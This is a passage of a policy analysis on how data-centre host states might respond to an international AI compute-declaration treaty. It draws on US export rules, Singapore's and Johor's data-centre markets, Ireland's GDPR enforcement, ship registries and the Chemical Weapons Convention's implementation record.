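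Ireland's network operators had accepted almost no new data centers in the Dublin area since 2021, which gave the state a similar advantage over companies that wanted to build there. But most of the equipment Ireland would have to declare first is in data centers that are already connected.

The Gulf states have plenty of energy and money, so they compete for tenants to fill very large campuses. They would lose more if a tenant chose another country. But they depend on the United States for advanced chips.

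Reputation matters most in Singapore and Malaysia, where investigators have already looked into servers that may have been diverted. AMRO thinks confidence in Malaysia's legal enforcement, especially on data privacy, helps attract investors. A credible register would support that confidence if the authority kept the register secure, but a leak of customers' details could damage it.

Malaysia also attracts both American and Chinese companies, and AMRO describes it as a "neutral destination" for them. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the US and Chinese governments would both receive the register. This would treat the two sides equally, but companies from each side would dislike it for the same reason. A hub whose tenants are nearly all American would have only one group of companies to reassure.

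### What Washington already demands

American export rules are the best evidence that hosts will accept reporting in exchange for chips. The rules have changed several times, and much writing on the subject still describes one that never took full effect. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licensing. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

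By then the United States had started making separate deals. In May 2025 the UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, prevent the diversion of American technology, and finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Press reports at the time said the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year in return, a fifth of them for G42. That figure came from a preliminary agreement, so it is not a reliable estimate of actual deliveries.

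In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. One GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so each company could receive nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the department did not specify in its announcement what the reports had to contain. That month, Saudi Arabia also signed a wider AI partnership with the United States, in which it committed to protecting American technology from foreign influence.

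The UAE's position has since improved. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved it from two groups of countries that face tighter export controls to Country Group A:5, the favored group that includes Ireland and other close American partners. Accepting oversight may have led to the change, but Emirati investment in America and the war with Iran could explain it just as well.

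The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where the agency sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if certain reports are filed with the US government. The exporter or whoever transfers the chips has to file them, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule also restores an older license requirement for several groups of countries, and the table shows how that requirement applies to each host.

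| Host | License needed because of the destination | Known reporting to Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | No | None specific to the country |
| Singapore and Malaysia | Yes, unless the buyer has an American parent and meets the conditions | Suppliers report on exempt shipments |
| UAE | Probably not, since July 2026 | Conditions on G42's 2025 approval |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes, if still in Country Group D:4 | Conditions on Humain's 2025 approval |
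| Qatar | Yes, if still in Country Group D:4 | Depends on each license |

Another part of the rule applies everywhere. Since November 2023, Chinese companies have needed a license to buy advanced chips for their foreign offices, a requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May. But they could still rent computing time on other companies' chips. Now suppliers need a license to send chips to any data center they know will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo.

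The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 990 × 16, or 15,840, units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The cloud company with 4,000 H100s in a rented hall would exceed it by renting a fifth of them to a Chinese customer. Data centers that already provided this much computing power have until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or risk losing future chip supplies. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

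To comply with US requirements, a data center has to find out who its customers are and who owns them, which is more than the register in the draft treaty requires. Companies that collect this information for the US government could later include it in a declaration at little extra cost.

The rule also gives host governments a direct stake in preventing evasion. The agency plans to watch for countries that tolerate it and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia or Singapore could use a good register to show that it does not tolerate evasion.

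The first honest count could be dangerous for a host government. If it revealed 5,000 chips that should never have reached Malaysia, the government would have given Washington evidence against local companies and perhaps against itself, so some officials would rather not count the chips. Without some assurance about how Washington would treat a government that reported its own problems, this risk seems to merit more concern than the cost of the paperwork.

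### Reporting to a second master

None of these reports goes to an international body, and a skeptic could argue that they make a treaty less likely to succeed. A Gulf government that has satisfied Washington already has its chips, so a second set of reports, to a body where China also has a vote, would add risks without bringing more chips. It might even annoy the United States if Washington had not joined the treaty.

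The American system also does little to develop a host government's own ability to check reports. When a supplier reports a shipment to an American cloud company in Johor, the report goes to Washington. Malaysian officials get no practice checking it and may never see it. They might also resent that an American company can avoid the license a Malaysian competitor needs for the same servers, and they might suspect that the next reporting system will favor American companies too.

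On the other hand, state-owned Gulf companies agreed in these deals to report on their chips when the reward was large and immediate, which suggests they do not consider such reporting unthinkable. But they were bargaining with one powerful supplier, so the deals do not show support for international oversight in general. The supplier's leverage also weakens with use. The UAE probably needs fewer licenses since its promotion in July, so a threat to withhold one carries less weight than it did in 2025.

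Host governments' response would depend largely on whether the United States joined the treaty. If it did, it could accept treaty declarations in place of the reports it requires, so hosts would file only one form and be rewarded with a continued supply of chips. Belfield's plan, which would let only states with certified regulators import the most advanced chips, relies on the same incentive. If the United States stayed out, hosts would have to weigh an international duty against the wishes of their main chip supplier, and most would probably side with the supplier.

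Sending the data to Beijing would remain a problem even with American support. Current US rules exist largely to keep advanced compute away from Chinese companies, and a list of chip locations would help anyone trying to evade those rules. A treaty could reduce the difficulty by giving the US and Chinese governments only national totals and letting only the international body's inspectors see individual sites. The draft by Scher and colleagues would instead give both governments information about individual sites, which would inform them better but give hubs more reason to refuse.

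## Whether laxer states would attract undeclared compute

A host government that dislikes declarations can resist them quietly. It can stay out of the treaty, or join and do very little, and wait for operators who would rather not declare. It would then be a regulatory haven, a jurisdiction that draws business because its rules or enforcement are weaker than elsewhere.

Writers on AI policy often worry that business will move to laxer places. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls this "regulatory flight" and leaves open which compute controls it would weaken most. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes that cloud companies help governments enforce AI rules, warns that companies could relocate or just move their workloads. OpenAI has also warned about "regulatory arbitrage," according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes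 the argument. OpenAI's warning needs support from a source with less at stake, because OpenAI would have to obey many of the rules in question.

### What would have to be true

For havens to undermine a compute declaration treaty, four premises have to hold:

1. Operators can move their chips, or the work they do on them, to another country.
2. Declaring costs enough to make them move.
3. Some host state gains by being lax.
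4. Nobody punishes the laxity enough to cancel the gain.

Each premise can be true of some operators but not others. A bank using 2,000 chips to detect fraud and a group planning a banned training run would have to fill in the same form, but only the group has a strong reason to avoid it.

A state can also be a haven in three different ways, which the table compares.

| Kind of haven | What the international body receives | How easily others would notice |
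|---|---|---|
| State outside the treaty | Nothing | Easily, since membership is public |
| Member without a declaration law | Whatever operators volunteer | Fairly easily, since laws are public |
| Member that does not enforce its law | A register that looks complete | With difficulty, unless they have other records or inspect |

A state outside the treaty offers operators the most freedom, but Belfield proposes, as do Scher and colleagues, that exporters stop supplying it with chips. An operator with long-term plans would probably prefer a member that never checks its register. New chips would keep arriving there, and customers would see an ordinary data center in a country in good standing. A member without a law falls between the two, because other governments could easily see that the law was missing but might accept for years that a bill was on its way.

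### Singapore's pause and the move to Johor

Singapore's pause on new data centers is the obvious test of whether operators can move. In *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (Chan, 2021), the trade minister at the time told Parliament that the government had approved 14 data centers with 768 megawatts of IT capacity on state-owned industrial land in the five years to early 2021, compared with 12 with 307 megawatts in the previous five years. In 2019, the government told the industry that it would stop releasing state land for data centers and stop companies from developing them on state land they already held. The pause lasted until 2022.

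Developers quickly moved to Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam (The Star, *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments*, 2024). GDS, a Chinese operator, invested about $3 billion in two data centers in Johor (The Star, *Moody's Ratings*, 2024). By early 2024, GDS and Bridge Data Centres together had 92 percent of Johor's running capacity, according to the market research firm DC Byte (*Data Centres in Johor*, 2024).

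A rough calculation suggests that demand displaced by Singapore's pause could in principle account for all of Johor's early growth, but not for the 1,110 megawatts that Johor has now. Singapore had been approving about 154 megawatts a year, so over three years it would have approved about 460 megawatts, slightly more than the 397 megawatts that Johor had running in 2024.

Other causes must have contributed. Fulcrum's *Data Centres, Energy Demand and Sustainability*, an analysis from a research institute in Singapore, lists rising demand for cloud computing and AI and Johor's supply of land, power, water and cables alongside the pause. Malaysia's main power company also introduced a fast track in 2023 that cut the wait for a grid connection from 36–48 months to 12. pv magazine's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers, citing energy concerns* (2026) adds low construction costs and cheap electricity.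 A developer in 2023 would have had good reasons to choose Johor even if Singapore had been open.

Some accounts also exaggerate the size of the move. Johor's data center committee reported growth from 10 megawatts at the start of 2021 to about 1,300 in November 2024, but Fulcrum's breakdown suggests more than two-thirds of that total was not yet operating. DC Byte's claim that supply grew a hundredfold in five years also counts early-stage projects.

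The pause is still good evidence that developers can put new buildings in another country within a few years. It is much weaker evidence about whether owners would leave existing buildings. Singapore had more than 70 data centers in 2021, according to *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (Gan, 2022), and has about 70 now, so owners did not leave in large numbers. But the pause placed no new burden on existing sites, so it gave their owners no reason to leave.

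The pause is even weaker evidence about declarations, because it was a ban. Developers could not build on state land in 2020 whatever they paid or filed, whereas an operator who files a declaration can carry on as before.

### The price of a form and the price of moving

For the cloud company with 4,000 H100s in a rented hall, a year of declarations would cost much less than moving abroad. Its chips cost about $125 million at 2025 prices. If it keeps them all busy and charges $2 per chip per hour, its revenue is about $70 million a year. If declaring them takes one full-time employee and some software, at $200,000 a year, that is 0.3 percent of revenue. Moving the servers would take them offline, and each lost week would cost the company $1.3 million, as much as nearly seven years of declarations.

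The conclusion for a company of this size would hold even if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of five. It is less certain for a university department with 24 chips worth $750,000, which might also need a fifth of an employee's time, but a university will not move to another country to save that time.

Other duties in the draft treaty could cost more than the form. If all 4,000 chips sat in boxes during the 14 days' notice required for a transfer, the company would lose $2.7 million in revenue. It could avoid most of that loss by giving notice while the servers were still on order, but only if the international body approved the transfer on time. Slow approvals therefore seem more likely than the register to drive away ordinary operators.

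Some customers care more about secrecy than money. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that customers may prefer the cloud providers least able to monitor them. Even a company that has done nothing wrong might dislike a register shared with Washington and Beijing if it worries about industrial espionage. A treaty that withheld customers' names and information about individual sites from other governments would remove much of this reason to move to a laxer state.

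Operators with something to hide would lose far more by declaring honestly than other operators would. The owner of 1,000 smuggled H100s could lose the whole cluster, worth about $31 million, and a group planning a banned training run would lose the project. Such operators would pay a great deal to avoid declaring. Because they would be a small part of the market, a haven might attract the chips it is most important to find without a visible change in any national total of megawatts.

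### The debate over Singapore's licenses

Singapore's new licensing law will be a better test than the pause, because it imposes requirements on operators without stopping them from building. Lee reports that during the parliamentary debate on October 6 and 7, 2026, MPs Sharael Taha and Saktiandi Supaat asked whether the new requirements could make Singapore less competitive and drive investment to regional rivals.

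Tan Kiat How, the minister in charge of the bill, argued that its clear framework gives businesses certainty. His ministry, MDDI, had made the same case when it introduced the bill, calling "predictable and credible rules" part of what Singapore offers investors. This is plausible for a building that will operate for decades, since a developer may fear a sudden rule change more than a known licensing requirement. Tan also said rapid data center growth had forced other countries to respond. Thailand froze approvals for new projects in 2026 while it wrote national standards, and Spain and Australia are preparing legislation.

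Pillai (2026) reports in *Data centre sector ‘politically salient’; Singapore takes practical approach to regulation* that Tan repeated in November that Singapore was not competing "for every megawatt." He did not promise that every investor would stay. The government seems to accept that some investment may go elsewhere and to think it can afford the loss. A host with unused data center space would find it harder to give MPs the same answer.

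Singapore's neighbors could attract data centers by setting laxer rules. Singapore's binding data center rules are the first in Southeast Asia, according to Eco-Business' *Singapore sets Southeast Asia's first binding data centre rules*, and Fulcrum found in 2025 that Malaysia's energy efficiency guidelines were unenforceable and worked mostly through tax incentives. But Malaysia has since tightened its requirements on power efficiency, water and renewable energy, according to an analysis by the ratings agency Fitch in Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026). Fitch thinks this may raise costs and slow construction, but also make the market more durable.

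For now, operators have little vacant space to move to. Occupancy in Singapore was above 95 percent in the first half of 2026, and only 0.7 percent of Johor's rented data center space was vacant. Companies also sought far more than the 200 megawatts that Singapore awarded in August, and Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor. That movement would again be due to a shortage of capacity, but in the statistics it would look the same as operators leaving to avoid the new law. Anyone who attributes such movement to the law in 2028 will first have to rule out the shortage.

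The sizes of new data centers may be more informative. If many new sites in Singapore have capacities of 2.9 or 9.9 megawatts, just below the licensing thresholds, licensing is burdensome enough to change operators' plans. If the sizes are spread evenly, it probably isn't.

The consultation on the bill suggests that laxer states would attract little undeclared compute. According to MDDI's summary, the 25 respondents generally supported the bill's aims and asked for simpler licensing procedures, recognition of existing international certificates and more time. These requests come from companies that expect to stay. However, the summary is the ministry's own, and a company that had decided to build in Johor had little reason to respond.

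### Ireland as the lead regulator for big technology firms

Whether a host state gains by being lax, and whether anyone punishes it, depends more on governments than on operators. Ireland's record on data protection is a useful comparison because a small state had to supervise some of the world's largest companies for the whole EU.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with its lead authority, the regulator in the country of its European headquarters. For Google, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and Meta, that country is Ireland. If Ireland's Data Protection Commission is slow or lenient, people in Germany and Spain are affected too. A compute treaty would depend on hub states in a similar way.

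The Irish office was small at first. It had about 21 staff at the end of 2011 and 29 in September 2014, when its yearly budget was €1.89 million, according to figures a minister gave the Oireachtas (2014). It was already responsible for the European offices of Facebook, LinkedIn and Apple, and worked above a supermarket in Portarlington, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commissioner to recruit new staff*. Ireland's communications regulator, whose responsibilities were only national, employed more than 120 people in 2012. The Irish Times' *Cantillon* reports that senior data protection investigators taught themselves to prosecute cases in the lower courts to save on legal fees.

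The government eventually paid for a larger regulator. The office had 280 staff and annual spending of €29.4 million in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025). Its staff was almost ten times as large as in 2014, and its budget more than 15 times as large. It had 295 staff by the end of the year, according to the law firm Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*.

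Critics said that enforcement did not keep up. In 2021, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, calculated that 98 percent of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved, according to *Is Ireland the GDPR bottleneck paralysing enforcement in Europe?* by the law firm Lewis Silkin. ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) counted only eight final decisions in big investigations since the law took effect.

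The group did not think money was the main cause. ICCL's *5 years* (2023) notes that Ireland's data protection budget was by then among the five largest in the EU, and criticizes the government for resisting an independent review of the regulator. If that is right, the problem had become a lack of will or poor management, and hiring more people would not have solved it.

The regulator says it is unfair to accuse it of having been soft on big companies. In its 2025 budget request, it noted that the European Commission had 270 people and €55 million to enforce a single law, the Digital Services Act. It had asked for about €10 million more for 2026 and got about €3 million. It also complained that the public spending department had ordered it to stop hiring for several weeks. A regulator has reason to stress its lack of resources when it asks for money, but the comparison with the Commission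 still weakens ICCL's argument, because a budget among the five largest in Europe can be too small for an office that is the lead regulator for so many of the largest companies.

Ireland's data protection fines no longer look like those of a haven. The regulator has imposed €4.04 billion since May 2018, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. Nearly all of the €530.77 million imposed in 2025 was against TikTok for transferring European users' data to China, the Data Protection Commission (2026) reports. These totals may include fines that have not been paid. TikTok appealed, and in June 2026 the Irish High Court upheld the regulator's findings but left the amount for a later judgment.

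The TikTok case also shows the risk of relying on declarations. In April 2025, TikTok told the regulator that some European users' data had been stored on servers in China, contradicting evidence it had given earlier in the inquiry. The regulator opened a second inquiry in July and inspected TikTok's offices. It had about 280 staff and could impose large fines, yet it seems to have learned about the servers from TikTok itself. A compute authority with 13 staff could easily accept a wrong answer about where chips are located, unless it had delivery records or inspected the sites.

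Other EU regulators could challenge Irish decisions they found too weak. In a cross-border case, the lead authority has to show them its draft decision. If they object and the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of all the national regulators, takes a vote that binds the lead authority. ICCL calculated that the board had imposed tougher sanctions in 67 percent of Ireland's decisions in EU investigations by May 2023.

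The board also told Ireland to open new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used people's data. The Irish regulator asked a court to annul those instructions and lost in January 2025 (Law Society of Ireland, *DPC’s challenge to EDPB powers dismissed*, 2025). The judgment confirmed that the board can make a national regulator broaden an investigation, a stronger power than correcting a fine.

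This system is slow, though. The board issued a binding decision about WhatsApp in July 2021, and a lower EU court refused to hear WhatsApp's challenge to it. The EU's highest court overturned that refusal in February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice upholds WhatsApp’s appeal*. After four and a half years, the courts had decided only that WhatsApp could bring its challenge. In that time, by the trend mentioned earlier, new AI chips would have become about eight times as efficient.

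Ireland is weak evidence that states gain by being lax. Most of the big technology companies there set up years before the GDPR, largely because of taxes, English-speaking workers and access to the EU market. Gentle supervision may have helped to keep them, but that effect would be hard to separate from the effect of the low tax rate. Ireland offers a stronger lesson about whom to punish. The European Data Protection Board changed the Irish regulator's decisions but never fined the Irish state. The companies bore the cost, so they had less to gain from a lenient regulator.

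A compute treaty could copy this by letting the international body order a national authority to reopen a file or inspect a site. But the board's power rests on EU law, which national courts enforce, and Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states have not accepted anything comparable. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could protect a favored host by refusing to approve a challenge inspection.

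### Ship registries and port inspections

Shipping offers a clearer case of states that sell their jurisdiction. Every merchant ship has to register in some country, called its flag state, which makes the rules on board and certifies that the ship is safe. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) calls for a "genuine link" between the ship and that country but doesn't define the term. An owner in Greece can therefore register a ship in Liberia and never send it there.

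Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, with about 10 million people between them, register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity. Private companies in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registries. Shipowners pay these countries fees in return for low taxes and the freedom to hire crews from anywhere. Some registries also keep ship ownership secret, and the worst hardly inspect anything.

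Some states do sell weak oversight, but ship registration is unusually easy to sell. Liberia can register a thousand more ships without building a dock, while a country that wanted to host a thousand more compute clusters would need buildings, cables and electricity for them. A small, poor country could not become a compute haven on the scale of a ship registry just by passing a lenient law.

Other governments responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-registered tanker, broke up off the coast of France and spilled its entire cargo. Four years later, 14 European countries, including Ireland, signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control. Their inspectors board foreign ships, detain unsafe ones until the owner repairs them, and share the results. The countries inspect ships more often if their flags have bad records,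 and can ban a ship after repeated detentions.

Ships face these inspections whether or not their flag state has joined the main treaty on pollution from ships. The treaty requires its members to treat visiting ships from nonmember countries no more favorably than others, so a shipowner who chooses a nonmember's flag still has to meet the treaty's standards to unload in Rotterdam.

Port inspections changed what some ship registries offer. A day in detention can cost a shipowner tens of thousands of dollars, so a flag that attracts inspectors is expensive even if its fees are low. Liberia and the Marshall Islands kept their low taxes and flexible crewing but gave up much of their laxity, and they now advertise the good inspection records they have had for years.

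The worst ship registries still attract business. Since Western countries restricted trade in Russian oil in 2022, many tankers carrying it have moved to registries with little ability to supervise them, such as Gabon's. Port inspections put pressure only on ships that need to use the inspecting ports. These tankers mostly deliver to countries that don't enforce the restrictions, so European inspectors seldom board them.

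Control over chip exports is the closest equivalent to a port's control over ships. A state from which Nvidia sells or ships chips can refuse to supply a host with a bad record, much as a port can turn away a ship. But a ship returns to port every few weeks, while a chip crosses the exporter's border once and may then run for five years or more. Once the chip has been exported, the exporter can only withhold replacements and upgrades. Governments could also damage a lax host's reputation, as an international body on money laundering does by publicly listing lax states.

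### Few suppliers, visible sites and small clusters

The strongest objection to the haven argument is that AI hardware is much harder to hide than money or a ship's paperwork. A haven would have to buy the chips for a large AI campus from other countries. Advanced chips come from few suppliers, so other states could compare those suppliers' sales records with the haven's register. Satellites can also find large sites.

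A supply cutoff would also hurt a host more each year. If performance per watt rises 1.6-fold a year, a host stuck with three-year-old chips needs about four times as much electricity as its competitors for the same computing. Commercial tenants would leave long before the chips stopped working. Hosting large clusters outside the treaty would therefore be a poor business unless a major chip producer also stayed outside. China is the most important such producer, because Huawei makes AI chips that do not depend on American permission.

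Small clusters would be harder to detect. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, a thousand H100s perform about 4 × 10^17 operations per second and would finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the size that the draft treaty prohibits, in about 29 days. The cluster would draw only 1.3 megawatts, so a satellite would probably miss it. If the chips came from a reseller, the manufacturer's records might also list the wrong country.

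*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also says that it may be important to detect black-market chips in smaller countries, because malicious users could exploit differences in regulation. Such chips could go straight from a crooked distributor to a country that doesn't declare honestly, without having to be moved out of one that does.

The reply is weaker still when computing time is rented from abroad, because the customer moves no hardware and can change hosts in a day. Using several hosts also hides how much computing the customer does. The new American rule on remote access starts at about 760 H100s per data center, so a Chinese company that rented 700 in each of five data centers would have 3,500 without reaching the threshold at any of them. Comparing the five data centers' customer lists could reveal this, but the register in the draft treaty does not list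 customers.

Some ways of finding undeclared compute do work on small clusters. Baker and colleagues argue that whistleblower programs and chain-of-custody checks, which follow each chip from owner to owner, could work even if a project used many small sites. They also suggest questioning suppliers of other specialized data center equipment. Scher and colleagues would interview researchers, hardware vendors and the technicians who install cooling systems. They also expect whistleblowers to come forward, because a treaty like theirs would exist only if many people were worried about AI.

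That expectation may be too hopeful for a small site. *Data Centres* (Hutchinson 2024), an article about Johor, describes one likely kind of data center as a building run remotely, with security guards who know some basic maintenance. The few people on site might not know what the servers were for. The people who could recognize a banned project might all be in another country, outside the reach of the host's whistleblower law.

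Detection doesn't guarantee a penalty either. Scher and Thiergart deliberately leave enforcement out of their study of verification, and the precedents suggest that enforcement is slower than detection. If inspectors found 1,000 undeclared chips in a member state, the first response would probably be a request for an explanation. The host could receive several such requests before another government cut off its chip supply.

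### Which premises hold

The table gives separate verdicts on the haven argument for ordinary operators and for evaders, because the answers differ so much that a single verdict would be misleading.

| Premise | Large commercial cluster | Small cluster with something to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can move | Yes for new sites and rented work, rarely for running servers | Yes |
| Declaring costs enough to make them move | Probably not | Yes |
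| A host gains by being lax | Yes, if it has space to fill | Hardly at all |
| The laxity goes unpunished | Unlikely, if chip exporters support the treaty | Likely, at least for some years |

The usual picture of a haven fits small clusters worst in the third row. A thousand H100s and their cooling might use 15 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, worth about $1.5 million at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. No government would risk its chip supply for that, but a corrupt official or a landlord with an empty hall might.

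A state can be lax without gaining from it, however. It may have no law, no inspectors or no interest in checking a building that looks like every other data center. Undeclared compute seems more likely to end up in such a state than in one that openly advertises secrecy. The treaty can therefore suffer the same damage even if the third premise is false.

Hubs are attractive to an evader, largely apart from their rules, because a cluster is less noticeable there. A cluster of 1.3 megawatts would be 13 percent of data center capacity in a country with 10 megawatts, and the power company might ask about it. In Johor it would be about 0.1 percent. An evader who wanted to stay hidden might therefore choose a busy hub with decent laws over a remote state with none, particularly if the hub's authority had too few staff to visit small sites.

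The right response depends on why the host state is lax. A government that sells secrecy will stop when doing so costs more than it earns, as some ship registries did. Threats would be much less effective against a government that joined in good faith but never managed to pass a declaration law, since its officials may not know how to write one.

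## How the chemical weapons treaty helps states write their laws

Dozens of governments have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and then gone many years without passing the law it requires. The treaty took effect in April 1997 and has 193 members. Its international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has spent more than two decades helping members write their laws, so its records are useful for judging what such help can achieve.

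The convention is also the closest precedent for a compute declaration treaty, because it depends on private companies in much the same way. Many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary uses. Phosgene, for example, was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A factory that makes more than a set amount of such a chemical reports it to the national authority, which reports to the OPCW in The Hague. Under a compute treaty, a data center operator would likewise report its chip count to a national authority, which would report to an international body.

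The chemical treaty is less of a burden on companies, though. Legitimate manufacturers don't want to sell nerve gas, so for most of them the treaty means paperwork and an occasional inspection. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid large training runs that some AI companies badly want to do. A state that struggled to pass the chemical law would probably find a compute law harder. But data centers matter more to a hub's economy than listed chemicals do to most members of the convention, so its ministers would give the bill some attention.

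### What members have to enact

Article VII of the convention requires each member to adopt "the necessary measures" and lets the member decide how to word its laws. A state has to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do. It also has to make violations a crime, including when its own citizens commit them abroad.

In 2013, members agreed on seven "initial measures," the minimum every member needs, even one with no chemical weapons and no plants to declare. The table shows how many of the 193 members reported having each measure in full by July 31, 2025, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The treaty's three lists of the most closely monitored chemicals are called schedules. A precursor is an ingredient used to make a toxic chemical.

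| Initial measure | What the law has to do | Members with it in full |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Define chemical weapons, toxic chemicals, precursors and permitted purposes | 139 to 148 |
| Control of listed chemicals | Make traders report imports and exports | 133 to 136 |
| Prohibitions | Ban chemical weapons and misuse of listed chemicals | 153 for weapons, 140 for listed chemicals |
| Penalties | Punish anyone who breaks those bans | 150 for weapons, 139 for listed chemicals |
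| Reach abroad | Apply the criminal law to citizens in other countries | 132 |
| Basis for regulations | Let ministers fill in the details later | 142 |
| National authority | Name the office that deals with the OPCW | 192 |

Every member except Somalia has named a national authority, which a government can do by sending a single letter. Far fewer can make traders report, which takes customs officers who know the chemicals and companies that keep the right records. A compute declaration would need similar cooperation.

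A member with chemical plants needs additional laws. It has to require licences for the few sites that may make Schedule 1 chemicals, which the treaty allows only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and it has to make other plants report what they produce. Its law also has to let OPCW inspectors in, including for challenge inspections, and require plant staff to help them. It has to protect the business information that companies hand over. In 2025, 118 members reported full legal access for inspectors and 127 reported full protection for confidential information, up from about 95 each in 2013.

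A compute treaty would rely most on rules of this second kind, which do not count toward the seven. The OPCW can therefore list a member's law as covering all initial measures even if inspectors could not enter a factory there.

By the OPCW's figures, the number of members with full rules for plants' first declarations fell from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025. States rarely repeal such rules, so the OPCW probably counted something different in 2013. The other comparisons with 2013 may be more reliable, but they also deserve some caution.

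### The 2003 action plan and the 2013 change

Six years after the treaty took effect, most members still had no complete law. In October 2003 they adopted the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003). It asked members having difficulty to tell the OPCW, preferably by March 2004, what help they needed. Under the plan, the OPCW would give sustained technical support to any member that requested it, and every member was to have its law in place by November 2005.

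*Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation* (Spence, 2005) covers the plan's first year, which Spence followed as a researcher at the OPCW. In February 2004, 52 of the 160 members had comprehensive laws. By June, 53 of 164 did, so the share had slipped from 33 to 32 percent. Few members had formally responded to the plan's requests, and few had offered to help others. The OPCW's Director-General attributed the delay to low awareness and priority, a lack of resources and experience, and governments' slowness in setting up national authorities.

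When the deadline arrived, members adopted the OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action* (2005). They praised the plan's "success" but recognized that a "sizeable number" of states still had work to do, and they set new dates. The decision contained no penalty. If a member didn't report its progress, the OPCW's Executive Council would consult it and ask it to correct the problem.

The chemical weapons treaty restricts trade in some listed chemicals with states that have not joined. This gives states a commercial reason to join, but a member can keep trading without passing a law to implement the treaty. Belfield's plan to make chip imports depend on a certified national system would close this gap, but the treaty's record provides no evidence of how well that would work.

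In November 2025, 20 years after the original deadline, *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues, 2025) was still reminding the members' annual conference of the duty to legislate.

The bigger change came in 2013, when the OPCW replaced the criteria it had used to assess members, which it now describes as obsolete and ineffective. An earlier OPCW paper had called for a "more tailor-made approach" based on each state's needs and abilities. The new criteria have a small core for every member and additions that depend on a country's industry. A Pacific island with no chemical plants can now meet them with a fairly short law. The OPCW can also see which part of a member's law is missing and offer help with it.

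The long-run trend is hard to judge because the OPCW changed its criteria between counts. It counted 52 comprehensive laws in early 2004 and 107 in 2013, but part of that apparent doubling may come from the change in criteria.

### From a sample law to a mentor

Template laws existed before the treaty took effect in 1997. The Commonwealth's *The UN Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1994) included an illustrative act with notes. The OPCW published its own kit for writing these laws in 2003 and has revised it since.

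The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) is a nine-page sample law of 28 articles that covers the initial measures. Square brackets mark what a government must fill in, such as the responsible ministry, the length of prison terms and the size of fines. Article 8 provides for a national authority with the powers and budget it needs. Articles 18 to 20 let ministers add rules on declarations, licenses, inspections and confidentiality. Article 23 makes it a crime to ignore the declaration rules or obstruct verification.

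Article 23 also has an exception under which refusing to let international inspectors in is not a crime of obstruction unless officials have obtained a search warrant. This is a normal protection against unreasonable searches, but it would fit badly with a 24-hour deadline for opening a site.

The kit comes with a notice that its provisions are illustrations, "not meant as model provisions." The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) had the same notice. However, the OPCW's *National Implementation* page now offers "Model Implementing Legislation" with suggested wording and commentary.

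The notice was sensible because countries write treaties into law in different ways. Some put everything about a treaty into one act, while others spread it across a penal code and customs rules. In some, a general clause gives treaty definitions the force of law, so a new act doesn't need to repeat them. The OPCW has found that some members cannot fit all the sample definitions into their drafting style. A government that pasted them in anyway could end up with two contradictory laws.

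A checklist avoids much of this problem. The OPCW's *National implementing legislation* lists each requirement with the treaty article it comes from, first for the initial measures and then for declarations, inspections and confidentiality. Drafters can write in their own legal style and still see what they have left out. The checklist also marks details that usually belong in regulations, such as the quantities above which a plant has to declare. A minister can then change a quantity without going back to parliament. The OPCW's *Legislation Compendium* collects laws that members have enacted, for drafters who would rather see how another country did it.

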